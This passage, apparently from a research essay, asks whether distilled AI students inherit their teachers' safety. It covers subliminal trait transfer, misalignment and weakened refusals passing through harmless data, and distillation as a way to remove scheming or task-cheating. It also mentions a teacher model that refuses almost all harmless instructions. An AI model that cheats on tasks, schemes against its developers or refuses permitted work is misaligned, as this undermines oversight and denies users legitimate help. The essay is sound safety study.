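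The check can be something other than a list of correct answers. The survey describes CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and the tests for them. The model's reward depends on the results of running the programs against the tests, and nobody has to supply a correct program. Running the code still determines whether a test passes, so the model cannot succeed just by agreeing with itself.

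Many systems use both loops and checkable rewards. STaR and AgentArk repeat or combine the model's own work and use an answer key to choose what to keep. AlphaGo Zero did much the same with a search and the results of finished games. As a result, nobody can tell from a finished system how much of its ability came from the loop and how much came from the reward.

There is much less evidence for the harder version, in which a person's judgement is the only standard. The puzzle learner succeeded at tasks that a program could divide perfectly. The book summarizer relied on human judgement and remained worse than people. None of the experiments took a system past human ability by the method Christiano proposed.

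### Ability is not evidence of safety

Deep Cogito calls iterated distillation and amplification an alignment strategy, but the results in its three announcements concern ability, speed and cost. The experiment with Qwen3-14B likewise measured accuracy and length. High scores of this kind say very little about whether a system is safe, as a comparison in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) makes clear. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1, then adds three existing kinds of safety training:

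| Safety training | Score on a mathematics test | Harmful requests that succeeded, first test | Harmful requests that succeeded, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| UnSafeChain | 89.1% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| SafeChain | 90.2% | 45.2% | 48.0% |
| SafePath | 90.4% | 25.6% | 32.8% |

The four versions are almost equally good at mathematics, but on the first safety test the worst complies with harmful requests more than twice as often as the best, so the mathematics scores don't reveal this difference.

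Even these safety tests are narrower than Christiano's notion of "benign". They measure how often a model helps a user who asks for something harmful. A letter-writing system could refuse every request from a burglar and still mislead honest customers to save the company money.

Leaving the person out also removes the original argument for imitation. A model that copies its own longer reasoning is not imitating a careful person, so its safety depends on its initial character and on how each round of training changes it.

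## Does a distilled copy inherit its teacher's safety?

Christiano's induction assumes that distilling a benign overseer yields a benign learner. In 2016 he could only argue for this, but researchers can now test something close to it. They give a teacher model a known trait, train a student model on the teacher's output, and check whether the student has the trait. A student can match its teacher's work without having the same traits, and it can also acquire some of the teacher's traits that nobody meant to pass on.

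### A love of cats in a list of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. The work appeared as a preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026, according to Hughes's news report *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model told to love cats continues lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489". A filter discards any reply containing anything but properly formatted numbers. A student model then trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instruction. When researchers ask for its favorite animal, the student may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud's experiments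 the filter removed between 23 and 38 percent of the replies, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and a teacher model that favored wolves. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training examples ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). Without a system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9 percent of its answers.

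These students trained with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was a fragile product of LoRA. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect in a much smaller model while training all the weights, so subliminal learning does not require LoRA, though it depends heavily on the settings.

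### Why the starting point matters

A short calculation shows how a list of numbers can carry a love of cats. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, this changes the teacher's output by JΔ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small step, of size η, to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If training measures closeness by squared error, the student's weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between the two moves is

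Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student moves in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, even if the input has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for small steps from a shared start. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) puts the same idea less formally. A teacher's love of cats affects its choice of numbers through chance connections, and a student needs the same connections to link those numbers back to cats.

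Cloud's attempts to pass traits between models with independent starting points mostly failed, which suggested that the transfer required a shared starting point. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 160 million parameters, some of which share their random starting weights or the order of their training data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

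| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
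| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually tiny. There were exceptions, including a gain of 61 points between two models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. The last column overstates the effect for the weaker pairs, because it leaves out the runs in which the student did not beat every control.

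In iterated amplification, starting each learner from the previous one would make the team's work easier to copy, but it would also make hidden traits most likely to pass on. The learner would already have its predecessor's traits, and training on text by copies of that predecessor would do little to remove them. If it trained only on its own typical output, its weights would hardly change. Its character would change mainly because of what the person adds and how the team combines its answers. This helps the induction if the predecessor was benign, but it also preserves any unnoticed flaw. The person may not find such a flaw by reading the team's letters, just as nobody could see a model's love of cats in the numbers it wrote.

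Having the person or another model reword the helpers' text might weaken the signal, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each one appeared, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo models.

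### Harmless answers from a harmful teacher

Experiments on safeguards are more relevant to safety than experiments on a harmless trait like a fondness for wolves. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering their internal activity as they wrote. They then had the weakened models answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts and trained copies of the original, safer models on those answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful test requests each model complied with.

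| Strength of the weakening | Llama 2 teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

To measure how much of the damage passed on, König and colleagues divided the student's increase by the teacher's. For the most damaged Qwen teacher, that gives

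(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost almost all its safeguards, while the Qwen student became less safe much earlier. A student's original training can evidently protect it from an unsafe teacher, but how well it does so varies by model.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) compared ways of training students to copy a misaligned teacher. The researchers made the teachers misaligned by training them on bad responses in a narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the same models before that training. Some students copied the teacher's answers to harmless prompts, while others matched the teacher's probabilities for every next word in those answers. A third group trained by on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored the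 words.

Misalignment passed to all three groups of students, least strongly to those that copied finished answers. On-policy distillation therefore does not prevent a student from picking up its teacher's bad traits. The prompts affected how much misalignment a student took on, and the teacher determined which kinds of task brought it out most strongly. Distillation from an aligned teacher also restored a misaligned student's alignment.

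In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that dispositions can pass between models with different starting points when the teacher writes ordinary text. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people to reach its goals, and another to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered questions in science and other subjects. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers.

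In test scenarios where a business goal conflicted with someone's welfare, a Qwen2.5-7B model distilled from the cautious teacher avoided harm 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for one distilled from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 percent. When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed, so the effect does not appear in every teacher-student pair.

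Much of the gap came from about 2 percent of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the effect.

Students of the two teachers did not differ consistently on two standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The letter-writing company could therefore check that a new system refuses to help burglars and still miss that it has become more likely to sacrifice customers for profit.

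### Copying a safer teacher

Training a student mostly on its teacher's refusals can make the student less safe, even though harmful dispositions can pass through harmless text. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 attempts, in ten languages, to obtain harmful content. Most of the responses were refusals. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1 percent of the time. After training, Gemma 2's rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent, and Qwen3's from 5.7 to 8.3 percent. Llama 3's rate also rose slightly, but the change could have been chance.

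Zhang and colleagues suggest that o1-mini's more sophisticated replies caused part of the problem. About a third of its responses discussed a borderline subject carefully instead of declining, for instance by steering an unsafe role-play in a safer direction. A weaker model may learn to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. Leaving these responses out of the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it, though the students were still worse at mathematics than before.

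Distillation can weaken safeguards even when the training data have nothing to do with safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students trained on harmless tasks became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. In König's experiment, however, students of unaltered teachers complied with only one or two more requests in 100 than their teachers did, probably because each student started as a copy of its teacher and so changed little in training. Learning from a different model changes the student's weights more and can disturb its safeguards.

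Training a student model on the reasons for a refusal makes it safer, but it keeps some of its earlier unsafe behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had strong teacher models read a safety policy and reason about whether a request complied with it. Student models then trained on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. Across seven teachers and six students, larger and safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students.

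The students' unsafe answers tended to resemble what their original models would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang used this resemblance to improve safety by generating eight answers to each request and choosing the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. On average, this cut the rate of successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent, depending on the test. In an amplification loop, a learner may likewise fall back on the habits of the model it started from, even after training to imitate a careful team.

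Researchers have measured honesty much less often than refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) comes closest to measuring it, with questions about events too recent for the models to know. Students of reasoning teachers declined to answer only 8.15 percent of these questions, so they usually guessed. On ordinary prompts, the students gave toxic answers 20.3 percent of the time and stereotyped 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 and 4.9 percent for similar models not trained by reasoning teachers, but they protected private information better.

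A student can also learn a safeguard without copying its teacher's excessive refusals. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student it guided became safer without starting to refuse harmless requests.

### Leaving a trait behind

An imperfect copy can be an advantage if the teacher has an ability that developers want to remove. Developers sometimes use training called unlearning to suppress a dangerous ability in a model. But the ability usually remains in the weights, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a copy of such a model would also have the hidden ability.

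Lee and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched their teacher almost perfectly, but the one that started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster when later trained on it. As in teacher hacking, how closely a student matched its teacher was a poor guide to its other properties.

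Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had merely suppressed it. Students with random starting weights again relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers. The results were similar when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

Training a new network from nothing is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

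(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

where α controls the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise. More damage makes the ability harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, the method protected as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On a more realistic test, in which Lee and colleagues removed knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons from a 2-billion-parameter model, other methods did about as well, and the model's general knowledge suffered.

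Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers whether the same approach could remove bad intentions. Suppose a model learned useful skills through reinforcement learning but also learned to cheat on its tasks, and its developers fear it now schemes against them. They could take the model from before reinforcement learning and train it to imitate the stronger model only on tasks where the stronger model behaves well, leaving out any cheating they detect. Filtering out cheating during reinforcement learning is harder, because the model learns useful things from the attempts in which it cheats, and the training would teach it to get around the filter.

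This could fail if the filter misses subtle sabotage. Even harmless examples may reveal enough about the stronger model for the student to develop a similar internal structure. Or perhaps any sufficiently capable model trained this way tends to become a schemer. Redwood Research rates techniques of this kind as mildly to moderately promising.

Subliminal learning provides some evidence for the second of these dangers. Tang and Yen's student models became more willing to accept harm after training only on correct answers. Askin and colleagues also cite research on realistic training in which removing the examples of cheating did not eliminate the misalignment that followed. Filtering the teacher's outputs therefore protects the student less than it appears to, especially if the student starts from a model closely related to the teacher.

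### Which traits get through?

| | Wanted traits | Unwanted traits |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to the student, at least in part | Harm avoidance (Tang and Yen); alignment from an aligned teacher (Askin and colleagues); refusal of harmful requests (*SafeSteer*) | Weakened refusals (König and colleagues); misalignment (Askin and colleagues); acceptance of harm (Tang and Yen) |
| Did not pass, or passed unreliably | o1-mini's refusals (Zhang and colleagues); reasoning about safety (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Refusal of harmless requests (*SafeSteer*); suppressed abilities, to students with random starting weights (Lee and colleagues) |

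Distillation does not favor good traits over bad ones. In two of these studies, the same method carried both.

The student's starting weights explain much of the pattern. Subliminal transfer through numbers is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model, and Lee's student kept its hidden Korean only when it started from a model that knew Korean. Starting from scratch removes more, but it also removes any safeguards the earlier model had, so the student has to learn them from its teacher.

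Whether the student inherits a trait also depends on whether the trait affects what the teacher writes during training. A willingness to accept harm slightly changes the teacher's word choice, even in a chemistry answer. A suppressed ability, such as knowledge of a language, may leave almost no trace, and a student cannot learn a whole language from a slight bias in word choice. This suggests that distillation removes knowledge better than it removes dispositions, though nobody has yet compared the two directly in the same models.

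Safeguards seem most at risk when the teacher is a different kind of model whose judgement the student cannot match. A strong amplified team could be such a teacher. Its best replies to difficult letters may depend on distinctions the student cannot draw, and the student might copy their helpful tone without their caution.

### Ten generations of owls

Nearly all these experiments copy a model only once, but Vo and colleagues repeated the process ten times. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to express a love of owls, then had each generate number lists to train the next generation. A filter allowed only digits, spaces and punctuation in the lists, and every generation began as a fresh copy of the original Qwen model.

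The three teachers mentioned owls in all their test answers, their students in 55.6 percent, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Most of the decline came in the first round, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and it then slowed. If every round had cut the rate by the same proportion as the first, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in only about 0.3 percent of answers. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

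The trait could also persist without showing in a model's answers. Without the usual standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers'. Vo and colleagues measured the difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model, then added it to the original model's activity. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of its answers, again without the instruction. A company that tested each new letter-writing system in only one setting could therefore miss a trait that had survived many rounds. However, these lineages were favorable cases for passing on a trait. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because unusually large shares of their lists passed the filter, and a fourth lineage, whose teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, did not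 pass on the trait.

Traits can also grow from round to round, but this seems to be rare. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained models on documents that earlier versions had written. The trait under study, which was misalignment in some trials, became stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. According to Vo and colleagues, each round in this study also restarted from the original model, so neither study shows what happens when each learner starts from its predecessor.

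All the teachers in these experiments are also single models, whereas the teacher in iterated amplification is a person working with many AI helpers. The love of owls entered each lineage once and was not renewed afterward. The person would take part in every round, and might renew good traits as fast as distillation loses them and correct bad ones that show up in the work. But the helpers would also take part in every round and would write most of the text.
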